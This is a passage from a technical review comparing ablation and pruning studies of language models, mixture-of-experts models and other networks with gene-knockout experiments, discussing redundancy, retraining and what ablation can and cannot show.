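Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They started from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. If a block of layers barely changes the total, the next layer should receive almost the same input without the block. They measured the change as an angle:

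distance = arccos(c) ÷ π

Here c is the cosine similarity between the stream before the block and the stream after it. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and ½ if they are at right angles. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest distance, usually a deep one, and briefly trained the model on ordinary web text to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

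The pruned Llama-2 models roughly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in more than 50 subjects, until 45–55% of their layers were gone. Their scores then fell abruptly to the level of guessing, which is 25%. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. The extra training improved these scores only modestly, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the remaining layers.

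Other measures showed damage much sooner. Predictions of the next word became steadily worse as more layers were removed, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell with any amount of pruning. To test whether GSM8K scores fell because the answers were long, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering the MMLU questions. Its scores again held up under pruning, which they take as initial evidence that deep layers matter for reasoning and not just for writing long answers. But writing out the reasoning lowered even the unpruned model's score from about 69% to 43%, so this was a poor test of useful reasoning.

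In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed 25% of the layers from newer models and retrained each model on answers written by its unpruned version. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its performance on tests where it only had to rate the answers provided, but 63% on tests where it had to write the answer itself.

They then gave the models a better chance to recover by retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems:

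| Model | GSM8K score before pruning | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Pruning had reduced Qwen to 2.1% and Llama to 0.9%. Retraining raised both scores a great deal, but large gaps remained, and much longer training may not close them. Minitron, a Llama model that lost half its layers, was then trained on about 94 billion words and word fragments. Shrestha and colleagues trained it somewhat further, but it still scored only about half as high on GSM8K as their comparison model. They treat this as only suggestive, because Minitron differs from their own pruned models in the share of layers removed, how its developers chose those layers, and the training data and methods.

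Part of the loss is in basic arithmetic. The researchers removed one layer at a time and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first piece of the answer. Removing certain middle layers of Llama reduced accuracy substantially, even though the model didn't have to write a long answer. Removing other layers had little effect, and the layers that mattered differed between models and tasks.

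A benchmark can also miss an obvious fault. Without layer 24, Mistral kept rambling after giving a valid answer, but its test scores did not drop accordingly.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) helps explain why deep layers are often removable. It finds that the computations in the second half of a model's layers depend little on one another, so deleting one of these layers disrupts the others less. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms that models underuse their depth across sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. But the first paper finds that nearly all layers seem to matter for the word the model is currently predicting.

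### Deleting experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word or word fragment. Qwen3.5-122B has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. According to *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), the experts hold 116 billion of the model's 122 billion weights. All the experts must stay in memory, so deleting half would save a lot of space.

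If the router in a mixture-of-experts model would have selected a deleted expert, it selects the next-highest-ranked one instead. A good score after pruning therefore shows that the substitutes are adequate for the test, but the deleted experts may still have been doing useful work.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, ran sample texts through a model and gave each expert a score:

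score = average of (router's weighting × size of the expert's output)

The average covers only the occasions when the router picks that expert, so a rarely used specialist can still score highly. They deleted the lowest-scoring half of the experts in each layer of two very large models and did no retraining:

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B, intact | Half removed | Kimi-K2, intact | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
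| Writing code | 63.6% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| Repairing real software | 54.0% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 16.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Half of the experts in each model look dispensable on the first two tests. Kimi-K2's results on the third test show how misleading it would be to rely on the first two alone.

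The models' performance depends heavily on which experts are deleted. When the researchers instead deleted the half that the router used least often, the code-writing scores fell to 1.0% for Qwen3-Coder and 5.6% for Kimi-K2, and neither model could repair any of the software. Some rarely used experts must therefore be essential in certain situations, much as IFNAR1 is against certain viruses. This result doesn't identify any single indispensable expert, because each deletion removed thousands at once.

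Smaller models can also lose many experts. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, removed about half of the experts from gpt-oss-20b without lowering its scores or changing the remaining weights. Removing a quarter sometimes raised the scores. They suggest that training creates this redundancy because it typically rewards the router for spreading work evenly, which discourages experts from specialising.

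A model that scores poorly after pruning may not need all the deleted experts. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) chose the remaining experts as a set and slightly adjusted their weights. For the same number of experts, this raised accuracy by up to 16.2 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

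Tseng and colleagues' method, HOPE, extends Lasby and colleagues' method with a term for each pair of experts that the router picks at the same time. With half of the experts removed, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, against 2.42 for Lasby and colleagues' method. The pair terms are not evidence that experts back each other up, because HOPE is based on squared error. If two missing experts each shift a layer's output by 1 in the same direction, the joint error is 2² = 4, while the separate errors add up to 2, so the interaction is positive even if neither expert can replace the other.

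### Maths without knowledge, and knowledge without maths

After layer pruning, models tend to keep their factual knowledge and lose some of their ability to reason. Expert pruning can do the opposite. Tseng and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-35B include both patterns:

| Experts removed | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 65.2% |
| The least-used 25%, judged on records of software repair | 15.4% | 61.2% |
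| 50%, chosen by HOPE using coding examples | 94.2% | 29.8% |

A researcher who saw only the MMLU scores would call the first set of experts nearly dispensable, and one who saw only the GSM8K scores would call the second set entirely dispensable.

The fall to 29.8% may overstate the loss of knowledge. Another model in the study scored only 26.7% on MMLU before any pruning, which suggests that the scoring sometimes missed correct answers. After the 50% removal, Qwen's score on a separate test of factual recall rose from 0.35% to 10.2%. Deleting experts can hardly have taught it new facts, so the change probably reflects how it phrased its answers. The collapse in maths is more convincing evidence of a real loss, because the same model answered almost all the questions correctly when other experts were missing.

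The sample texts help explain why pruning affects some abilities more than others. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by their contribution to texts from different fields. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same field, but by only 15–24% between samples from different fields. An expert that seems inactive on code may therefore contain neurons that matter for medicine.

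Zhou and colleagues used texts from a mix of fields to decide which neurons to delete. Keeping 75% of the neurons preserved 91–98% of the models' original performance on average. Broad samples are a sensible precaution, but they cover only what the researcher thinks to include. If the texts contain few dangerous requests, for example, pruning could remove experts that help the model refuse them, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the loss.

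### The Junk DNA Hypothesis

Pruning can also target individual weights. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argue that these small weights matter for difficult tasks. The name comes from genetics. Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, and geneticists once called much of the rest junk, but some of it turned out to control when genes are active.

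The hypothesis needs a measure of difficulty, and Yin and colleagues used six. They counted a task as harder if:

- the model had fewer examples to train on;
- a multiple-choice question had more options;
- the model had to find the answer in a longer passage, or had no passage at all;
- the prompt contained fewer worked examples;
- the model was further behind people, as a share of the human score;
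- the model had to produce a fact itself instead of choosing from a list.

The fifth measure defines a test's difficulty as the model's shortfall from the human score, as a percentage of the human score. Vicuna-13B scored 78.35% on a test of physical common sense where people score 95%, which gives a difficulty of 17.5%. A science test had a difficulty of 60.4%.

The researchers found that pruning generally did more damage as tasks got harder. Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights without any drop in its MMLU score when the prompt included five worked examples, but the same removal lowered the score when the prompt had none. Two methods that use more sophisticated criteria to choose which weights to remove gave the same pattern, and they helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

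Some of this pattern could come from measuring the loss as a fraction of the unpruned score. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, and pruning halves its knowledge to 15%. With two options per question, its score falls from 65% to 57.5%, a loss of 12%. With four options, it falls from 47.5% to 36.3%, a loss of 24%. The measured loss is about twice as large with four options, although the model has lost the same knowledge. This objection doesn't apply to the number of worked examples, which doesn't affect the chance of guessing correctly.

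Yin and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.975 to 1.0 for pruning, compared with 0.316 to 0.872 for quantization, which stores every weight less precisely instead of deleting some. These figures are less relevant to the hypothesis than they seem, because each one covers a single level of difficulty. It measures how consistently the damage grows with compression, not whether harder tasks suffer more.

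To find out whether training could undo the damage, the researchers compared several ways of preparing RoBERTa, an older language model, for new tasks. In one, they set the small weights to zero but let training change them, and the resulting models did worse than models that had started with their original small weights. In another, they kept the small weights fixed at their original values and trained only the rest. They could freeze 90% of the weights on easier tasks, and up to 70% on harder ones, without hurting performance. The original values of the small weights were therefore useful, apart from giving the model more numbers to adjust.

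Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because they trained the pruned models on particular tasks with far less data than the original training used. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model could manage if it trained without those weights from the start.

The later results on layers fit the hypothesis fairly well, because retraining on maths problems did not fully restore the pruned models' maths performance. The results on experts fit it less well. With half of its experts removed, Kimi-K2 did slightly better at repairing real software, which is a hard task, while its multiple-choice score fell by 13.7 points. The effect of pruning depends on whether a task uses the deleted parts as well as on how difficult the task is. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that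 a layer's importance depends on the task, the metric and the model.

### ZenBrain under light and heavy load

A part can also seem unnecessary because the system has spare capacity. Bering (2026), in *ZenBrain*, describes a memory system for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Bering simulated the system and switched off 15 components one at a time, measuring how well it retained facts and found the relevant ones. A component met the criterion for mattering if its removal changed the result in the same direction in all ten runs:

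| Load | Facts stored | Days simulated | Daily rate of forgetting | Components meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 1 of 15 |
| Challenging | 400 | 50 | 0.20 | 7 of 15 |
| Stress | 500 | 60 | 0.25 | 10 of 15 |

Under stress, nine of the ten removals made the system worse and one improved it slightly. Five of the removals caused losses of about 90% or more, though they had no effect under moderate load.

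Bering calls this "cooperative masking". To see how it can arise, suppose the system can find a fact only if the fact's strength is at least 1, and three components each add 1. If forgetting subtracts 1, a strength of 2 remains, and the system can lose any one component and still find the fact. If forgetting subtracts 2, only 1 remains, and losing any component makes the fact impossible to find.

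The count of 10 out of 15 in one way understates the effect under stress, because the other five components could not have made a difference. Four of them multiply every fact's score by the same number, which cannot change the ranking, and the simulation never triggers the fifth.

The statistical evidence is also stronger than the reported p-values suggest. Bering reports a p-value of 0.0051 for each of the ten, which is above the stricter threshold of 0.0033 for testing 15 components, but that value comes from an approximation. When all ten differences have the same sign, the exact test gives 2 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.0020, which is below the threshold.

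The main weakness is that Bering designed the system, the simulation and the stress levels. The simulated components are simplified stand-ins whose values Bering chose, and the rules for forgetting largely determine when each one matters. Bering also owns the business that develops ZenBrain. To Bering's credit, the October 2026 version corrects earlier errors, discloses the five components that could have no effect, and presents the wider relevance of masking as a conjecture.

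The simulation shows that masking can happen, but not how common it is in working systems. In a test on conversation data, a simpler version of ZenBrain without separate memory layers scored marginally higher than the full system (0.059 against 0.058). That test did not cover the 15 components or put the system under comparable stress, so it can't tell us whether a real agent would need them.

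## Removing a part compared with retraining without it or replacing it

Someone who asks whether a system needs a part may have any of three questions in mind:

1. What happens if the part disappears from the finished system?
2. How well would the system work if it had developed without the part?
3. How well would it work if something else did the part's job?

Ablation answers the first question, and retraining without the part answers the second. An inherited gene deletion is more like retraining than ablation. The answers can differ, as they did for the zebrafish gene egfl7. Some researchers also use "ablation" to mean retraining. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), for example, defines an ablation study as retraining a model without one of its inputs.

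### Early evidence from image models

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed that removing something and retraining without it can give very different results, although they removed parts of the input rather than parts of the model. Their original network classified photographs with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the necessary information, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on anything like the altered photographs.

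Retraining can also fail to show that an input is informative. Hooker and colleagues point out that if several inputs carry the same information, a retrained model may lose no accuracy until all of them are removed.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether image classifiers need certain parts if they are trained without them. They pruned whole channels, which are groups of units, and then either trained the remaining network further or trained a network of the same reduced shape from random weights. In one case, on a large set of photographs, a classifier scored 73.31% before pruning and 72.56% after pruning and further training. The network trained from random weights scored 73.03%, so it hardly needed the missing channels. When they pruned individual weights on the same set of photographs, training from random weights did worse than further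 training.

*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports the opposite result for channels. With a better schedule for the size of the training steps, the pruned networks did better than those trained from scratch. The outcome of such a comparison therefore depends on how well researchers train each version.

The result can also depend on size, because removing a part usually leaves a model with fewer weights. In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by widening the simpler model to 2.41 million weights, against 2.44 million for the full one. Over ten training runs, the full model's extra components brought no reliable gain in classification, but the results did not establish that the simpler model was equally good.

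### When ablation overstates a part's importance

*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) describes a case in which ablation made some parts look about ten times as important as retraining did. The networks labelled each of 4,096 positions along a stretch of DNA with one of two ancestral populations. They had nine blocks, each combining information from positions further apart than the block before it. The first block gives the network access to 9 positions around the one it is labelling, and all nine blocks together give it access to 2,049. Researchers call this span the receptive field and usually treat it as the limit of the context a network can use.

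Normalization can bypass that limit. Apart from a learned scale and shift, a normalization layer computes

output at position t = (value at t − mean) ÷ spread

Some networks compute the mean and spread over the whole sequence. Suppose four positions have the values 2, 2, 2 and 6. The mean is 3, so subtracting it turns the first value into −1. If the last value rises to 10, the mean becomes 4 and the first value becomes −2, even if the two positions are too far apart for any block to connect them.

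In Tian's networks, each distant value had only about 0.003% as much influence on a position's output as the value at that position. Together, these small influences are as large as the direct influence and have the opposite sign, because adding the same amount to every value leaves the output unchanged.

The mean roughly indicates to the network which label is more common in the sequence, which is very useful if labels come in long runs. In the main simulation, the label changed an average of 0.29 times per sequence, so about three quarters of the sequences had a single label. For an artificial task with similar runs, Tian calculated that the best possible accuracy is about 55% from 9 positions and 95% from the whole sequence. It is 93% from the proportion of each label alone.

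To measure what the eight longer-range blocks contributed, Tian ablated them from trained networks and also trained one-block networks from scratch. Guessing would give 50%. At the middle of five difficulty levels, the accuracies were:

| Normalization | All nine blocks | Eight blocks ablated | One block, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position separately | 95.1% | 51.4% | 57.7% |
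| Over the whole sequence | 96.1% | 55.1% | 91.6% |

With separate normalization, the two methods roughly agree. Ablating the eight blocks lowers performance by 43.7 points and retraining without them lowers it by 37.4, so the network does need the wider receptive field. With whole-sequence normalization, the drops are 41.0 and 4.5 points, a ratio of 9.1. Averaged over all five difficulty levels, the ratio is 8.3. On real DNA from the 1000 Genomes Project it is 16.1, but this ratio is imprecise because the drop from retraining was only 1.8 points and varied considerably between three training runs.

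Tian's explanation is that every block contains its own normalization layers, so ablating blocks removes part of the route by which information about the whole sequence reaches each position. The measured effect of ablation includes that loss. A network trained with one block learns to get the same information from the normalization layers it has. A further comparison supports this explanation: the ratio was only 1.3 when the layers pooled values along the sequence during training but used fixed averages afterwards.

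The table suggests that the ablation damage has a second cause. The surviving block still has normalization layers, but its weights developed alongside eight other blocks and may no longer suit the network. The ablated network performs close to chance with either kind of normalization, and the two rows differ mainly in how well a newly trained network does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the missing normalization layers and how much from the mismatched weights.

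Ablation also overstated how much more the difficult tasks depend on the long-range blocks. When Tian ablated only the six longest-range blocks, the network kept 79% of its above-chance accuracy on the easiest task and 28% on the hardest. Retrained networks kept 97% and 90%.

This particular problem is probably uncommon. Of 13 published sequence-labelling models that Tian checked, only two normalize along the sequence when in use, and doing so helps less as labels change more often. Language models such as GPT-2 normalize each position separately, so the problem does not affect ablations of their attention heads.

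### Training a language model to manage without a part

A trained GPT-2 model needs LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream, but can learn to do without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model irreparably, so they replaced one LayerNorm block at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. In the largest version, GPT-2 XL, this raised the average prediction error on one collection of text only from 2.374 to 2.399.

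More training did not close the remaining gap. On a less heavily filtered version of the same collection, the average error rose from 2.44 to 130.2 while the median hardly changed, apparently because the altered model was extremely overconfident on a few passages. The experiment began with models originally trained with LayerNorm, so it doesn't show that developers could have trained them without it.

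Yeast can also adapt after losing a gene. In *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014) let such strains evolve in the laboratory. The strains compensated for the loss, but the changes had harmful side effects in new environments. According to *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories*, about 20% of the protein-altering mutations in this study and a similar one probably disabled another gene. A strain that has recovered its growth therefore differs from the original by more than the missing gene.

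Ablating a finished model cannot test claims about how models develop. One such claim is that language models must form induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, before they can learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with 1 billion weights but gave it no training signal for the 31.7% of words in the text that it could have predicted by such copying. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of an ordinary model.

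They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after seeing a few examples. The new model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples never included the right answer, the new model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Models therefore don't need strong copying to learn these tasks. But the new model still had some induction heads, and the main comparison used one training run of each model.

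Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, instead trained models with a substitute, a component that can predict the next word by pointing to an earlier position in the text. These models copied repeated sequences better than ordinary models did, yet in one test they had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13–15. The number of induction heads a model develops thus depends on what else can do the copying, but this does not mean that an ordinary model could lose nine of them after training without harm.

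### A tool that an agent needs only for its information

In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a substitute for one of an AI agent's tools. The agent answers questions about a database by writing SQL, the standard language for database queries. It has a list of business terms but not the names of the tables and columns that hold the data. Its translator tool turns a structured request in those terms into SQL, and the agent can find the table and column names only in that SQL. Removing the translator therefore takes away both the translation and the names.

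To separate the two losses, the researchers built a lookup tool that gives the table and column behind each business term but translates nothing. Let A be the agent's success rate with the translator, S its success rate with the lookup tool instead, and C its success rate with neither. Then

A − C = (A − S) + (S − C)

The left side is the ordinary ablation effect. The first bracket measures what the translation adds when the agent can get the names either way, and the second measures what the names add. This interpretation requires the two tools to reveal the same information. In one set of tests, each tool revealed an average of 19.7 columns per task. The translator revealed 90% of the columns needed for the correct query, and the lookup tool revealed 92%.

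The researchers used 332 tasks on two database systems, SQLite and BigQuery, and ran each condition three times. The table shows four of their eight combinations of model and database, with success rates in per cent and effects in percentage points:

| Model and database | Translator (A) | Lookup (S) | Neither (C) | Ablation effect | From translation | From names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
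| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with coded names | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 | 9.6 | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |

In the first two rows, the translator's names help a lot, but its translation does a lot of harm. These effects nearly cancel, so the ablation effect is small and not statistically significant. Ablation therefore makes the translator look less important as a source of names than it is.

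In the third row, the researchers had replaced all table and column names with codes such as "c_06e4c", which the agent could not guess from the business terms. Removing the translator now ruins the agent's performance, so the tool looks indispensable. Yet the lookup tool still beats it by 8.4 points, exactly as before. Removing the translator does more harm because the names are harder to guess, not because the translation is more useful. Khoeurn and colleagues call such a tool "necessary, not unique".

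Ablation correctly shows that this agent fails if the translator is removed and nothing replaces it, but it does not follow that the agent needs a translator. Joint ablation would not have revealed that the agent can work without one, because the lookup tool was not part of the agent until the researchers added it. GPT-2's backup heads, by contrast, are already in the model.

The translator hurts performance partly because it cannot express every query. The agent spends several steps on it and then usually writes the final query itself. On BigQuery, Gemini reused the translator's SQL in only about 10 of 197 final queries per run. Gemini also sometimes called the translator in the wrong format, but excluding those failures still leaves the translator with a disadvantage of about 5.3 points on SQLite, down from 8.4.

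The two versions of the agent also had different instructions, which might have favoured the lookup tool. But when the researchers removed the detailed guidance from both, the gap on SQLite widened to 12.3 points. The lookup tool did better in all eight combinations, six of them significantly. All the results come from one agent with one imperfect translator, so they do not show that translation is generally useless, and a better translator might beat the lookup tool.

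### Human replacements for essential yeast genes

Geneticists can run the same kind of test on a gene whose loss is fatal. *Systematic Humanization of the Yeast Cytoskeleton* identifies 101 yeast genes that help build or maintain the cell's internal scaffolding, are essential for growth in standard laboratory conditions and have human counterparts. The researchers replaced the scaffolding's main structural genes with human genes, some of which kept the cells growing. A cell that dies without such a gene needs the gene's function, but another gene may be able to provide it.

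A suitable replacement is not always available. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, a review, reports that more than half of the human genes its authors' group tested could not replace their yeast counterparts. The review cautions that a failed swap doesn't prove that the two genes have different functions. A human gene might do the same job in human cells but fail in yeast, for example because its protein no longer fits the yeast proteins it must work with.

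## How far the comparison between genes and AI components holds

Geneticists can study many people with different genomes but can rarely experiment on them, whereas AI researchers can remove any component they choose, though often from only one trained model. Another difference is that natural selection shaped genes, while training shaped a model's components.

### One trained model is a sample of one

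People in different populations who lack the same gene have survived its loss with different sets of other genes. Testing GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences is more like examining one person 100,000 times. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each trained model as one sample from a population. These models can differ in design, training data and initial random weights, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

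Wang repeated the ablation of GPT-2 small's copying heads in five other models. In each model, Wang removed the five leading induction heads, then the community of heads that contained most or all of them. The table shows how much of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence each removal destroyed:

| Model | Five leading heads | Whole community (number of heads) | Same number of random heads from outside it |
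|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |

Tests on GPT-2 medium alone would suggest that the model hardly needs its five leading heads for copying, but tests on GPT-2 small would suggest the opposite. Ablating whole communities gave more consistent results, although in GPT-Neo ablating even random heads did a lot of damage.

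The most important kind of head can also differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes ablations on the name-copying task in several models. The heads that mattered most in GPT-2 small were those that copy the name. In Pythia 1B they were heads that attend to the previous word, and in OLMo 1B they were heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. Pythia and OLMo both prefer the right name almost 100% of the time, so this difference doesn't show in their performance.

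Models also differ in how much redundancy they have. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes heads that favour what a model learned in training over what a picture shows, in models that answer questions about pictures. Ablating all these heads together changed some answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of those answers would not have changed if only one head had been ablated, whichever one it was, compared with 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B.

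These comparisons mix several causes, because the models differ in size, design and training data. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers can train the same design on the same data several times, starting from different random weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 designs in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, training each of the smaller ones 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small five times. They matched every attention head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run that attended to the most similar parts of the text. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the most stable layer and 0.70 in the least stable, which was near the middle of the network.

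The researchers ablated heads in only one run of each design, so they could not check whether a dispensable head in one run has a dispensable counterpart in another. They found a weak tendency for the less reproducible heads in later layers to be more important. If that is right, some of the most important heads in a given model have no close equivalent in other runs of the same design.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeats the ablations in five training runs of a small physics model with 16 heads. The same six heads were the most important each time. This consistency is surprising because, as Trott points out, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Retraining from new random weights should change which numbered head does which job, so it is worth checking how independent the five runs were. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence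 Transformers* (2026) gives a counterexample from small models trained on nested brackets. One retrained model was about as accurate as the others over long distances but relied on attention in a different layer.

A few runs cannot establish that a part is generally dispensable. If removing it does no harm in five out of five runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45% (the upper 95% confidence limit, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). With 50 harmless removals out of 50, that limit falls to about 6%.

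### Why a gene's survival is evidence of use

Mutations break genes in every generation. If losing a gene makes no difference to survival or reproduction, the broken versions can accumulate until few working copies remain. A gene that is a perfect backup for another but never helps should therefore decay. So if nearly everyone still has a working copy of an old gene, that gene has probably been useful.

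It need not have been useful often. Suppose gene A does a vital job but fails by accident in a fraction d of people, who die unless they have gene B. Mutation breaks a fraction u of the copies of B in each generation, and only people with two broken copies lack the backup. In a large population with random mating, the losses from selection eventually balance the new mutations when

share of people without B = u ÷ d

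provided that d is larger than u. If u is 1 in a million and d is 1 in 1,000, only 1 person in 1,000 lacks B. But 999 out of 1,000 people without B would never need it, so a study of 50 such people would have a 95% chance of finding no harm at all. Selection can thus respond to a benefit that is far too rare for health records to reveal.

Duplicate genes may rarely back each other up. Shen and colleagues found that only about 4% of human paralogue pairs interact in a typical cell line, as one would expect if most duplicates had lost their shared function.

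A gene's survival is still imperfect evidence that it is useful. In a small population, chance can outweigh a slight disadvantage, and a recent duplicate may not have had time to decay. Survival also reflects past conditions, so a gene might persist because of an infection that its carriers no longer encounter.

### What training preserves

The number of heads in a model is no evidence that the model needs them all. GPT-2 small has 144 because its designers chose that number, and training would not have removed any that were useless. What a head computes is better evidence of usefulness. Random weights do not copy names, and training adjusts weights to reduce errors in predicting the training text. A head that reliably copies names was therefore probably useful at some stage of training, or developed from something that was. But it might have stopped being useful later, and ordinary training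 has no equivalent of the mutations that can break an unused gene.

Weight decay comes closer. With this common addition to training, each step also shrinks every weight slightly:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of the decay, and the gradient measures how the error changes with the weight. If the gradient is zero, the weight shrinks. With ηλ = 0.00003, about 5% of it would be left after 100,000 steps. A weight stays large only if training on the data keeps offsetting the decay, much as a gene stays intact only if selection keeps removing damaged copies.

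Mutation gradually destroys an unneeded duplicate gene, but weight decay can leave two attention heads sharing a job that one could do. In its simplest form, weight decay acts like a penalty on the square of each weight. If a job needs a total weight of 1, one weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two weights of ½ have a total penalty of ½, so decay favours sharing the job. An attention head's output depends on products of weights, and for a product of two weights, the penalty is the same whether one head does the job or two share it.

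If a backup contributes nothing until the main part fails, training reinforces it only when the main part is sometimes disabled, as dropout can do. Otherwise, weight decay should gradually weaken the backup. A working backup in a model trained with weight decay but without dropout therefore probably does something in the intact model as well.

Bali and colleagues found that weight decay made heads considerably more similar across runs of their deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. This suggests that weight decay reduces the number of arrangements that training can produce. The study did not test whether removing the heads that remain does more harm to the models.

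### What complete control could not reveal about a microprocessor

An AI researcher can run the same text with and without a component, restore the component exactly and remove any combination of others. Methods such as conditional co-ablation depend on this control. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much such control can achieve in a system that people already understand. They applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console.

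They had a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors that was accurate enough to run video games. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*:

- Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the games.
- Removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three.
- The remaining transistors, at most 385, affected only one or two games.

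The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, which some games happen to use in ways that others do not. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from these results alone that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". A fourth game could give a different pattern.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors, nearly half of the chip, caused no failure in the test, but engineers are unlikely to have included that many useless parts. More plausibly, starting three games uses only some of what the chip can do, and the test would miss a fault that appeared later in a game. The experiment also removed transistors one at a time, so it does not show that the chip would work without all 1,565. The simulation eliminated random variation and uncertainty about what was missing, but the test still checked only whether the games started.

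Language models pose a similar problem. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. The circuits found by one method seemed important, since ablating them did more harm on most tasks than ablating random sets of similar components. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks. For the second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Much of what the methods found, especially MLP blocks, was shared by many tasks. When the researchers searched for individual neurons instead, the results were more specific to each task but varied much more between examples.

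### When two causes are each enough

Ablation studies also face a logical problem that better tests would not remove. Most of them rely on a counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's version, which Mueller discusses, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test the breaking depends on neither, although it would be odd to conclude that neither rock helped break it.

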